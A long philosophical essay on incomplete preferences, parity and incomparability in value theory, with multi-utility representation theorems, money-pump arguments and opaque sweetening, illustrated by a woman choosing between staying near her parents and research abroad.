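The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations by the attitudes it is fitting to have. A is better than B if one ought to prefer A, and the two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B. A person can prefer either option, be indifferent, or have a gap, meaning none of those attitudes. At least one of these four responses must be permissible, so there are fifteen possible sets of permissible responses and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, conceptual space for fifteen value relations. In one of them a gap is the only permissible response, so Rabinowicz can allow for incomparability as well as parity.

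Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, use this idea to explain why some hard comparisons are harder than others. They find it difficult to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and easy to favour him over Salieri. They propose counting permissible orderings. One thing is better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and *almost better* if it ranks higher in nearly all.

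Suppose there are ten permissible orderings of the woman's futures, and B is above A in six of them. In one of those six, B's lead is so small that adding 500 euros a year to A reverses it. A+ is then above B in five of the ten, so the money strengthens the case for staying, but staying is still not better than leaving. If she received 50,000 euros instead, staying might rank higher in nine of the ten and be almost better. This gives believers in gaps the gradation that Broome says they lack.

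Unlike "better", however, "almost better" can go round in a circle. Suppose there are ten futures and ten orderings of them. The first ordering runs from future 1 down to future 10, and we make each later ordering by moving the top future of the previous one to the bottom. Future 1 is above future 2 in nine of the ten orderings, future 2 is above future 3 in nine, and so on down to future 10, which is above future 1 in nine.

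Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to resist Parfit's argument that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Each step of the argument makes lives slightly worse and the population much larger. If some steps lead to a population that is only almost better, the last population need not be better than the first. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) object that this response has serious drawbacks, because another step-by-step argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker and more compelling assumptions.

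Another problem is that the proportion of permissible orderings with A above B can change when a third future is added, even if nothing about A or B changes. Suppose only two orderings of A and B are permissible, one with A on top and one with B. A is above B in half of them. If a third future, C, is added and the permissible orderings are A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, A is above B in two thirds. Hájek and Rabinowicz offer the simple proportion as one measure among others, but any measure needs some reason for the weight it gives to each ordering.

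On this account, a reasonable person may rank futures in many different ways. If the woman puts A first and her sister, in the same position, would put B first, neither is mistaken.

### Where the accounts differ

If the woman is offered A+ or A, all four accounts predict that she will take A+ if she chooses rationally. A+ is better than A on Raz's view and on Chang's, better on every sharpening of "better", and higher in every permissible ordering. If she is offered B with either A or A+, all four accounts allow her to take either option, because neither is definitely better or one that she ought to prefer. Observing one choice from each pair therefore can't show which account is true.

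The accounts differ over what more thought could achieve once she knows all the facts. If A and B are incomparable, she can only confirm that there is no answer and then pick. If "better" is vague, she can adopt a more precise meaning, but she has no reason to choose one such meaning over another. If several orderings are permissible, she may come to prefer A and be entitled to do so, but preferring B would be just as correct.

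Chang thinks that when the options are on a par and the reasons the woman finds in the world do not decide the matter, she can commit herself to her parents and so give herself a new reason to stay. Staying may then be better for her, both now and when similar choices come up later. She can also drift, which means taking A without committing herself to anything, and then she has no new reason. Broome replies that a commitment will not always be enough, because the woman still has to weigh the value she has created against her other values and may find that she cannot.

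A completion of her ranking is a total ranking that keeps the preferences she has and fills in the gaps. If she had a hidden preference for every pair, as epistemicists believe, one completion would be correct and we could in principle find it. None of the four accounts guarantees a best completion in advance. With parity, her commitment may make one completion right for her, so nobody could have discovered it beforehand. If several orderings are permissible, we might fill each gap by following the majority of them, but this can produce a circle instead of a ranking, as it does with the ten futures above.

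The accounts also disagree about whether she has made a mistake if two choices leave her with A when she could have had A+. On Monday she takes B rather than A+, and on Tuesday, when A+ is no longer available, she exchanges B for A. If the options are incomparable, each choice was permissible and she may have done nothing wrong. Rabinowicz would say that she may prefer B to A+, or A to B, but not both, because those two preferences and her preference for A+ over A would form a cycle. Broome objects that she may have changed her mind overnight, which is not a fault.

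Broome himself thinks she definitely made a mistake. On any sharpening where A+ is better than B, she chose wrongly on Monday. On every other sharpening, B is at least as good as A+ and therefore better than A, so she chose wrongly on Tuesday. There may be no fact about which choice was the mistake. Broome does not conclude that she should have kept B on Tuesday, since she may reasonably have regretted Monday's choice and paid 500 euros a year to reverse it.

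## Utility theory without completeness

If the woman has a gap between her two futures, no single utility function can describe her preferences, whichever account of the gap is right. Economists and mathematicians have worked out what can take its place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness is appropriate or even convenient (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). They also imagined describing incomplete preferences with several numbers at once, but did not develop the idea.

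### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He considered all the axioms of utility theory inaccurate as descriptions of people, but found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. A person asked about a highly hypothetical situation that she will never face may feel that she cannot answer honestly. She may also prefer not to make a decision at all if it is too complex for her intuition.

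A person may also be able to give a rough answer but not an exact one. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. She may be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to.

His point about hypothetical situations applies to nearly every pair of complete futures, since nobody will ever have to choose between most of them. But a person may have a preference she never needs to use, so his point is a better reason not to require a total ranking than to deny that she has one.

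Aumann dropped completeness and kept three other conditions, which apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes.

- *Transitivity* works as before, and prevents her preferences from forming a cycle.
- *Independence* requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The same must hold for any other chances and in the reverse direction. This condition allows a lottery's utility to be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.
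- An *Archimedean condition* rules out values with absolute priority. Suppose that replacing Y with a lottery between X and Y makes it better than Z, however small the chance of X. Then Z must not be better than Y itself.

The Archimedean condition excludes the preferences of someone who always puts family first and considers work only to break ties. Suppose Y and Z are equally good for her family, Z is better for her work, and X is better than both for her family. She prefers Z to Y, but she prefers a lottery between X and Y to Z, however small the chance of X. She can rank every pair, so her preferences are complete, but they fail the condition because no gain at work can make up for even the smallest loss to her family.

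Aumann proved that, with finitely many basic outcomes, a person who satisfies the three conditions has at least one utility function that is consistent with all her preferences. If she prefers X to Y, then *u*(X) is greater than *u*(Y), and the utility of a lottery is still the average of its outcomes' utilities. But we cannot infer her preferences from the utilities, because *u*(X) may also be greater than *u*(Y) when she has a gap between X and Y.

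The cocoa example shows why. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, the two lotteries are worth 0.25 and 0.75, and any utility for cocoa between those numbers is consistent with her stated preferences. If we pick 0.5, cocoa ranks above a lottery with a 40% chance of tea, and if we pick 0.3, it ranks below. She has expressed no preference between cocoa and that lottery, so either utility function adds one.

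Aumann (1964) later corrected another theorem from the original paper, which was false as stated. He showed that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger assumption replaces his Archimedean condition.

### A set of utility functions

We can avoid adding preferences by using several utility functions together. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under the conditions below, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

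*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*.

Here E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under lottery *p*. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Unlike Aumann's single function, it lets us recover all her preferences. She prefers *p* to *q* if every function in the set gives *p* at least as high an expected value as *q* and at least one gives it a higher value. She is indifferent if every function gives the two lotteries the same expected value. She has a gap if one function ranks *p* higher and another ranks *q* higher.

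Two utility functions are enough for the cocoa example, one that assigns cocoa 0.25 and one that assigns it 0.75. Cocoa is then better than the lottery with a 25% chance of tea and worse than the lottery with a 75% chance. For chances between 25% and 75%, the two functions rank cocoa and the lottery in opposite ways, so she has a gap.

The theorem requires transitivity and independence, as Aumann's does, and two further conditions:

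- *Continuity*: if she finds each lottery in one sequence at least as good as the matching lottery in another, and both sequences approach a limit, she must find the first limit at least as good as the second. A preference cannot disappear just because we move from lotteries that are arbitrarily close to the limit to the limit itself.
- *A compact space of prizes*: a finite list of prizes qualifies, and so do all sums of money from nothing to a million euros. The continuous utility functions in the theorem are then bounded, so every lottery has a finite expected value.

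Geometrically, replacing one lottery with another is a shift of probability from some prizes to others, with a direction and a size. Independence means that whether a shift is an improvement depends only on its direction, not on its size or the starting lottery. Together with transitivity, this means that two improvements in a row are also an improvement. Continuity means that if every shift in a convergent sequence leads to a lottery at least as good as the starting one, so does the limit of the sequence.

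The acceptable shifts then form a closed cone. Any such cone is the region on the right side of some set of flat boundaries, each corresponding to a utility function. A shift is on the right side of a boundary if it does not lower that function's expected value. If preferences were also complete, then for every shift, either it or its reverse would be acceptable. The cone would then fill at least half of the space, so one boundary, and therefore one utility function, would be enough.

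The form of continuity matters when there are very many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues study a weaker form, which concerns only what happens as the chances in a mixture of two lotteries change. With countably many basic outcomes, this form and independence guarantee that a set of utility functions represents the preferences. With uncountably many, some preferences satisfy both conditions but have no such set. McCarthy and colleagues show that adding a further axiom, countable domination, restores the guarantee. There could well be uncountably many complete futures, since two lives may differ by any fraction of a second. But the preferences that lack such a set are complicated orderings, and nothing suggests that they resemble ordinary hesitation between two careers.

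### Scoring the two futures

We can now describe the woman's preferences with two utility functions. Both score her whole life, one by a standard that puts family first and the other by a standard that puts work first. With the family-first score listed first, staying near her parents is A = (8, 4) and research abroad is B = (5, 7). An extra 500 euros a year makes either life slightly better by both standards, so we add 0.5 to each score to get A+ = (8.5, 4.5) and B+ = (5.5, 7.5).

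| Future | Family | Work | Average | 0.7 family, 0.3 work | 0.3 family, 0.7 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| B+ | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

A+ beats A on both scores, so she prefers it. Neither A+ nor B beats the other, because B has the higher work score (7 against 4.5) and A+ has the higher family score (8.5 against 5). There is a gap between A and B for the same reason. These are the judgments in the small-improvement argument, so they are consistent with one another and with transitivity.

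Averaging the two scores instead makes A and B equal at 6, which turns the gap in her preferences into indifference. It also places A+ above B by 6.5 to 6, a preference she does not have. The average is still one of Aumann's utility functions, because it respects every preference she does have, and the same is true of any other weighted average that gives both scores some weight. With weights of 0.7 for family and 0.3 for work, A is ahead of B by 6.8 to 5.6, but with the weights reversed, B is ahead by 6.4 to 5.2. Her preferences do not determine which weights to use.

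Even the tie at 6 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dubra and colleagues show that the set of functions is unique only in a sense that still lets us stretch one function without changing the preferences it helps to represent. If we double all the family scores, A becomes (16, 4) and B becomes (10, 7). A+ still beats A on both scores and still does not beat B, but the averages are now 10 for A and 8.5 for B. Someone who proposes averaging the two scores therefore has to say how much family counts as equal to how much work, which the woman cannot do.

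The scores also measure how much A must improve to rank above B. A would need 3 more points on both scores to match B on work, which would take 3,000 euros a year if every 500 euros added another half point to each. Treating A and B as exactly equal would wrongly predict that any smaller sum would make A better.

An assistance game that includes both functions would not solve this problem. If Russell's robot gives family and work a probability of one half each and must choose before learning more, it will maximise the average and pick A+ over B. In a multi-utility representation, no function in the set is the correct one, so the robot could not learn which to keep by gathering more evidence.

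### Gaps that come from beliefs

The woman's scores differ because she has more than one standard for judging a life. But a person with a single standard can also have gaps in her ranking if she does not know how likely the outcomes are. The economist Truman Bewley developed this idea in a 1986 discussion paper, later published as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. The paper builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

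In Bewley's theory, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. His theorem assumes that her preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition. It also assumes that if she knew the state of the world, her preferences would be complete and the same in every state, which is why the theorem gives her only one utility function. Her probabilities must also match any that are objectively known, so she can compare any two lotteries with known odds.

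Suppose, for this example only, that the woman has one complete ranking of fully described futures. Staying is worth 6, and going abroad is worth 9 if the post lasts and 2 if it ends after the first contract. She thinks the chance that it will last is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the expected value of going is between 4.8 and 6.9. She cannot rank going against staying, or against a slightly better version of staying worth 6.5. This gap in her ranking of the options passes the small-improvement test, but it disappears once she learns whether the post will last.

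The preference gaps Bewley describes therefore do not count against Russell's claim. The two films would show her whether the post lasts, and Russell's other formulation is about lotteries over complete futures, which assign a probability to every outcome. A counterexample to either formulation must be a gap that remains once the person knows the facts or the odds.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates the two sources of incompleteness, indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's model captures indecisiveness in beliefs with many probability distributions and one utility function. The model for tastes has one probability distribution and many utility functions, as in the family and work example. The paper gives the axioms behind the model for tastes. It also shows that, given independence and continuity, a condition of partial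 completeness identifies the preferences that fit one model or the other.

Real people may be indecisive in both ways at once. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use a more general model with a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions. A person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility for every pairing of a distribution with a utility function. In one of their examples, a patient must choose between a treatment that should give her 20 more years at 70% quality of life and one that should give her 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but she may not accept this as the right way to trade length against quality. She might then have no preference even if she trusted both forecasts completely.

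Karni and Vierø also propose ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. For tastes, they take a lottery with known odds and find the range of guaranteed sums that she considers neither better nor worse than the lottery. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known chances of winning. In their model, the width of the range of chances she cannot rank against the bet equals the difference between her highest and lowest probabilities for the event. For the woman and the post abroad, that is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3, whatever the stakes or her tastes. These methods are harder to apply to futures because they need prizes that we can vary in small steps, such as money.

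### Choosing without a best option

Whatever the source of the gaps in her preferences, the woman may still have to choose. A natural rule is to apply Sen's standard to her preferences and allow any *maximal* option, meaning one to which she prefers no available alternative. She may then take A or B. If A+ is also available, she may not take A, because she prefers A+.

Bewley adds the assumption that a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers. The woman therefore stays where she already lives, whether that is near her parents or abroad, so the same preferences can lead to opposite choices. Bewley claims only that this inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He uses it to answer the objection that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited through a series of trades.

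Inertia could also explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Suppose the woman's brother puts the chance that the post will last between 0.2 and 0.5. He is more pessimistic than she is, but their ranges overlap, so no odds would make both of them prefer betting to not betting. If his range were 0.1 to 0.3, they could agree on a bet. In the standard theory, any difference in their probabilities would be enough for them to agree on one.

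The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule than maximality. In his book *Hard Choices* (1986), he rejected the assumption that a person's values always form a single ranking. He argued that people must often choose before resolving a conflict among their values, and that a rational choice then only has to be *admissible*. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines an admissible option, for sets of both probabilities and utilities, as one that has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible pairing of the two.

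A compromise shows how the rules differ. Suppose the woman could also take a part-time research post two hours from her parents, and this future, C, scores (6, 5). A has a lower work score than C and B has a lower family score, so she prefers neither to C, and C is maximal. But no weighted average of the scores makes C the best of the three. With equal weights, C scores 5.5 while A and B each score 6, and with any other weights, A or B leads C by more. Levi's rule therefore excludes C if the permissible utility functions are the family score, the work score and all their weighted averages.

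There is a good argument for excluding C. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (6.5, 5.5), both higher than C's. A person who satisfies the independence axiom therefore prefers the toss to C, so C is not maximal either if she can toss a coin. It is odd that she prefers the toss to C when she prefers neither A nor B to C, and critics of incomplete preferences have emphasized cases involving risk.

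Now suppose that the part-time post is better and C scores (7, 6). C still comes second to A on family and second to B on work, and she still has a gap between C and each of the others. But C is now the best option whenever family has a weight between one third and two thirds, so Levi's rule allows it. Comparing the options two at a time shows no difference between the two versions of C. Levi marks this difference in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* by distinguishing options that are "second worst" from options that are not, and he uses the distinction to argue that we cannot always judge a choice by comparing options in pairs.

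But Levi's rule needs more information than her preferences provide. If only the family score and the work score are permissible, and not their averages, even the better version of C is never best and the rule forbids it. Adding the averages makes C admissible without changing any of her preferences, because an option that beats another on both scores also beats it on every average of them. Levi required a person's set of probabilities to include all such averages. The same requirement for values is plausible if a person in conflict is open to compromise, but someone torn between two callings might reject every compromise between them.

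Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare both rules with a third, which picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. When the woman was unsure whether the post would last, going abroad was worth 4.8 at worst and staying home was worth 6, so this rule favours home, even if she already lives abroad. It ranks every pair of options, but only by making her cautious. With a single probability distribution and one utility function, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

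### What the theorems leave open

Given these results, total rankings can't be defended on the grounds that we need them to reason precisely about choice. A set of utility functions is as exact as a single function, and it distinguishes options a person can't rank from options they are indifferent between. If Russell's idealisation is useful, it must be because it is close enough to the truth or easier to work with.

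The theorems are not evidence that anyone's preferences have gaps. A person with complete preferences can satisfy the same axioms, and a single utility function then represents her preferences. Experiments are needed to find out how many functions a given person requires. She may also violate the remaining axioms. Bewley says that experiments seem to show that his axioms do not describe behaviour accurately, and that he keeps them because they have some normative justification. If a person's preferences violate independence, no set of expected utilities represents them, whether or not the preferences are complete.

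The theorems also don't explain where the functions come from. In the example, we started with family and work and derived the woman's preferences from them. Dubra and colleagues start with the preferences and prove that a suitable set of functions exists, but those functions need not correspond to anything she has in mind. Someone who agrees with Broome could treat them as ways of making "better" precise, and someone who agrees with Rabinowicz could treat them as permissible orderings. For Raz, they could be just a convenient way to record which options are incomparable. All three can use the representation, so it doesn't help us choose between their views.

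A set of utilities also requires more precision than Aumann's reasons for doubting completeness suggest. His cocoa drinker could not name the exact odds at which she would switch to the lottery. A set of utilities replaces that switching point with two exact points, the odds at which her preference for cocoa ends and the odds at which her preference for the lottery begins, and she may be no more able to name those. Broome's objection to gaps with perfectly sharp edges applies here too, and a set of utilities is probably best understood as another idealisation, though it assumes less about her than a total ranking does.

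## Whether gaps in a ranking make an agent irrational

A set of utility functions can describe the woman's preferences exactly, but that does not show that she can act on them sensibly. Critics of incomplete preferences make two main objections. The first is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can trade its way to an outcome it likes less than one it could have kept. The second is that such an agent's preferences about risky options conflict with its preferences about their results.

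### The money pump

Broome and Rabinowicz disagreed about whether the woman made a mistake when she gave up A+ for B and then B for A. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a *money pump*, because a trader could repeat it and take a little more from her each time. Money pumps work best against cyclic preferences, like those of Russell's pizza customer, who will pay for every swap because she prefers each new pizza to the one she holds. The woman's preferences allow her swaps but don't require them, so she could equally well have kept A+ and avoided the loss.

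She can also protect herself by looking ahead. If she swaps A+ for B, she may later end up with A, which is worse than A+, and she cannot end up with anything she prefers to A+. So it seems sensible to refuse the first swap.

In 2022 Gustafsson designed a series of offers in which this precaution works against her. Suppose she is about to stay near her parents with an extra 1,000 euros a year. This future, A++, has a family score of 9 and a work score of 5. She knows that she will receive four offers in order and that accepting one ends the series. If she refuses them all, she keeps A++.

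| Offer | Future she would get instead of A++ | Family | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ (stay, with 500 euros extra) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | A (stay, with nothing extra) | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | B+ (go abroad, with 500 euros extra) | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | B (go abroad, with nothing extra) | 5 | 7 |

She has a gap between every version of staying and every version of going. Gustafsson's argument works backwards from the last offer.

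- At offer 4 she has a gap between A++ and B, so she might end up with either.
- At offer 3 she can take B+ or go on to offer 4. Going on might leave her with B, which is worse than B+, and can't give her anything she prefers to B+. As a precaution, she takes B+.
- At offer 2 she can take A, or refuse and then take B+ at the next offer. She has a gap between A and B+, so she might do either.
- At offer 1 she can take A+ or go on. Going on might leave her with A, which is worse than A+, and the only other possibility is B+, which she does not prefer to A+. As a precaution, she takes A+.

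She ends up with A+, although she could have kept A++ by saying no four times. Unlike the simple pair of trades, this series forces the loss on her at the first offer. Gustafsson adds that a trader could run many such series in a row and ruin her.

The argument relies on several assumptions besides precaution. It assumes that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson also assumes *decision-tree separability*, which means that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has already turned down.

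The series of trades must also be possible, which is less obvious for complete futures than for fruit. If the woman goes abroad for a year and then comes home, her future contains a year abroad, so she hasn't got A back. We can avoid this problem by supposing that she makes all the trades on paper in one afternoon, before anything happens, and that she doesn't care how she spent the afternoon.

### Remembering what one turned down

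Writers on AI have often claimed that an agent must behave as if it had a utility function or else lose money for nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems*. He points out that an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid such losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI system indifferent to whether people shut it down.

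The policy changes every step of Gustafsson's series. If the woman reaches offer 4, she has already turned down B+, so she will refuse B and keep A++. At offer 3 she chooses between B+ and A++, and may take either. At offer 2 she refuses A, because she has already turned down A+. So if she refuses offer 1, she will end up with A++ or B+. She prefers A++ to A+ and has a gap between B+ and A+, so she has no reason to pay 500 euros a year as a precaution.

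We can prove that the policy works whenever she has the option of keeping what she holds. Suppose she holds H and has never passed up anything she prefers to H, and someone now offers her Y. The policy would leave her stuck only if it ruled out both refusing Y, because she prefers Y to H, and accepting Y, because she earlier passed up some X that she prefers to Y. Transitivity would then imply that she prefers X to H, which contradicts the assumption. She can therefore always follow the policy, and she never ends up with anything worse than an option she passed up. Sami Petersen has formally stated this kind of reply.

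*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also identifies decision-tree separability as the critical assumption. There is some reason to accept it. Suppose two women with the same preferences both have B and can swap it for A. One turned down A+ yesterday, but the other never had the chance. Thornley's policy forbids the first woman to swap and allows the second to, although they now face the same choice. This resembles the mistake of finishing a bad meal because one has already paid for it.

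But finishing the meal is a mistake because the diner would prefer to stop, whereas Thornley's policy never requires the woman to act against a preference. It only helps her choose between options when she has a gap. She has to make such choices somehow, and remembering what she turned down is a better method than tossing a coin. The pizza customer, however, can escape her cycle only by refusing a pizza she prefers to the one in her hand. Gustafsson himself accepts, in a paper with Tomi Francis, that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

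Gustafsson has therefore shown that an agent with gaps will lose if it takes precautions and ignores what it has turned down. But an agent with gaps will not lose if its preferences are transitive and it follows Thornley's policy.

### Filling the gaps in advance

An agent that follows this policy acts as if it had a complete ranking, but which ranking fits depends on the choices it happens to make. If the woman chooses B over A+ and then refuses to swap B for A, she acts like someone who ranks B first, A+ second and A last. More generally, if she ends up with an option and prefers none of the others she was offered, there is always a way to complete her preferences that puts this option first. If she had kept A+ instead, a different completion would have fitted, so a completion that fits one history of choices doesn't predict what she would have done in another.

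In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell make the stronger claim that an agent with gaps can often do better by committing in advance to a completion. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that nothing need be wrong with such an agent. In their example, he and Lorell share a pizza and change the topping only if both of them want to. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They will therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and will miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would suit them both.

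They can fix this by agreeing beforehand to accept each of the two swaps with some probability, chosen so that they are as likely to eat anchovy as before. The agreement then only turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni.

The woman can do the same. Suppose a coin toss decides her situation. On heads she will have A and can swap it for B, and on tails she will have B and can swap it for A+. If she follows Bewley's suggestion and leaves the status quo only for something she prefers, she will refuse both swaps. If she commits herself to accepting both, her chance of B is still one half, but the other half is now a chance of A+ instead of A. (If heads were twice as likely as tails, she could keep the chance of B constant by accepting the swap on heads only half the time.)

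Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this loss. If the coin lands heads and she refuses B, she ends up with A, but nobody has offered her A+, so she has not turned down anything better. His policy protects her from ending up with something worse than an option she passed up, but it doesn't guarantee her the best mix of chances.

There are four plans she could adopt before the toss, with these expected scores:

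| Plan | Heads | Tails | Family | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A | B | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Accept both swaps | B | A+ | 6.75 | 5.75 |
| Accept only on heads | B | B | 5 | 7 |
| Accept only on tails | A | A+ | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Accepting both swaps beats refusing both on each score, which leaves three plans worth considering. None of these beats another on both scores, but each is best for some weighting of family against work. Accepting both is best if family has a weight between about 0.42 and 0.5. Accepting only on tails is best if the weight is higher, and accepting only on heads is best if it is lower. So whichever of the three she adopts, she will act as if she had a single utility function.

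In this sense, Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent who avoids bad plans looks like a utility maximiser. But she did not need a utility function to reject the bad plan. Her two scores were enough, provided she compared whole plans instead of judging each swap separately. She cannot use them to choose among the remaining plans, so she still has a gap between A and B. If she faced another set of plans tomorrow, she could choose one that fits different weights.

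Wentworth and Lorell call their argument an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The pair in their example look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade, and they must agree about how likely each offer is. It is also not obvious that the woman should prefer a plan to accept both swaps. On heads, the plan gives her B instead of A, and on tails it gives her A+ instead of B. She prefers neither result to what she would otherwise have had.

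### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised this problem in 2010. In his case, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*, a fair coin decides what the agent gets from each of two options. For the woman, they would be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The case for taking the sweetened option is that she has an even chance of staying or going either way, and the sweetened option also gives her 500 euros a year. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the reasoning with two bets on a coin toss. The first pays 4 dollars on heads and 2 on tails, and the second pays 1 on heads and 3 on tails. The first bet pays less on tails, but anyone who likes money should take it, because it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which prize, and an even chance of 4 or 2 dollars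 is better than an even chance of 3 or 1.

The general principle is *stochastic dominance*: an agent should prefer one option to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Both of the woman's utility functions also rank the sweetened option higher, with expected scores of (7, 6) compared with (6.5, 5.5) for the plain option.

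Some philosophers argue that she need not take the sweetened option. On heads she will compare B+ with A, and on tails A+ with B, and she has a gap between the futures in each pair. So she already knows that she won't prefer the result of the sweetened option once she learns how the coin landed. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that she may therefore choose either option, because what ultimately matters is the outcome she gets. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar principle in the same year.

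Hare cautiously favoured the sweetened option, and Rabinowicz also rejects the principle that makes it optional. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody thinks that critics have been too quick to dismiss Hare's view for sometimes requiring an option that cannot turn out better, but he raises another objection to it.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always defer to what our better-informed selves will think. Suppose one bet gives the woman A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives her A on heads and A+ on tails. She knows that after the toss she will not be indifferent between their results, but she should be indifferent between the bets now. Anyone who thinks she may adopt her later lack of preference must explain why she may not also adopt her later lack of indifference.

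They also consider the idea that only outcomes matter. One way to apply it is to count a state of the world for an option if she prefers that option's outcome there, and to ignore any state where she has a gap. This leads to a cycle. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three bets:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

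G1 gives a better outcome than G2 in state 1, and she doesn't rank their outcomes against each other in the other two states, so she would have to prefer G1 to G2. For the same reason, she would have to prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1.

Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the reasons for and against each outcome. In the woman's case, the plain option is better for family and the sweetened option is better for work if the coin lands heads, and the reverse is true if it lands tails. Without the money, these differences would balance exactly, and the money is a reason to take the sweetened option. So she can care only about outcomes and still have a good reason to take it, even though its outcome is not better overall than the plain option's, whichever way the coin lands.

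They also give a direct argument, which requires her to be indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails and getting the reverse. If she is, she should prefer the sweetened option to the plain one with heads and tails swapped, since it is better by 500 euros whichever way the coin lands. By transitivity, she should then prefer it to the plain option too.

To show that she should be indifferent to the flip, Francis and Gustafsson introduce something much worse than either future, such as being poisoned (P). Surely she does not care which side of a coin gives her A and which gives her P, and the same is true of B and P. They then consider three equally likely states.

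| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | P |
| 2 | P | B | A |
| 3 | B | P | A |
| 4 | B | A | P |

Each bet differs from the previous one only in that P has changed places with A or B, so she should be indifferent between the two. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between bets 1 and 4. Both give her P in state 3, so we can ignore that state. She should therefore be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting B in state 1 and A in state 2.

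The step that ignores state 3 relies on the *sure-thing principle*, which says that states in which two options have the same outcome should make no difference to which one we prefer. Some theories of risk reject this principle. But someone who accepts both it and transitivity, and still thinks the sweetened option is optional, must say that it can matter which side of a coin gives her A and which gives her poison, which is a lot to accept just to be allowed to turn down 500 euros a year.

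### Negative Dominance

Opaque sweetening compares two bets, but a similar problem arises when one option is certain. The better version of C, the part-time research post near her parents, scores (7, 6), so she prefers it to a coin toss between A and B, which has expected scores of (6.5, 5.5). But her ranking still has a gap between this version of C and each of A and B, so she prefers it to the coin toss without preferring it to either possible outcome.

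Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle that rules this out. According to *Negative Dominance*, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. (A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one outcome.) If preferences are complete, the principle means only that one lottery is at least as good as another when every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second, which nobody disputes. Lederman thinks the principle is just as plausible for an agent whose ranking has gaps, because the woman will live one of the lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself.

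Negative Dominance is weaker than the principle that makes choosing the sweetened option optional. The agent prefers A+, a possible result of the sweetened option, to A, a possible result of the plain one, so Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the sweetened option. It is also consistent with stochastic dominance.

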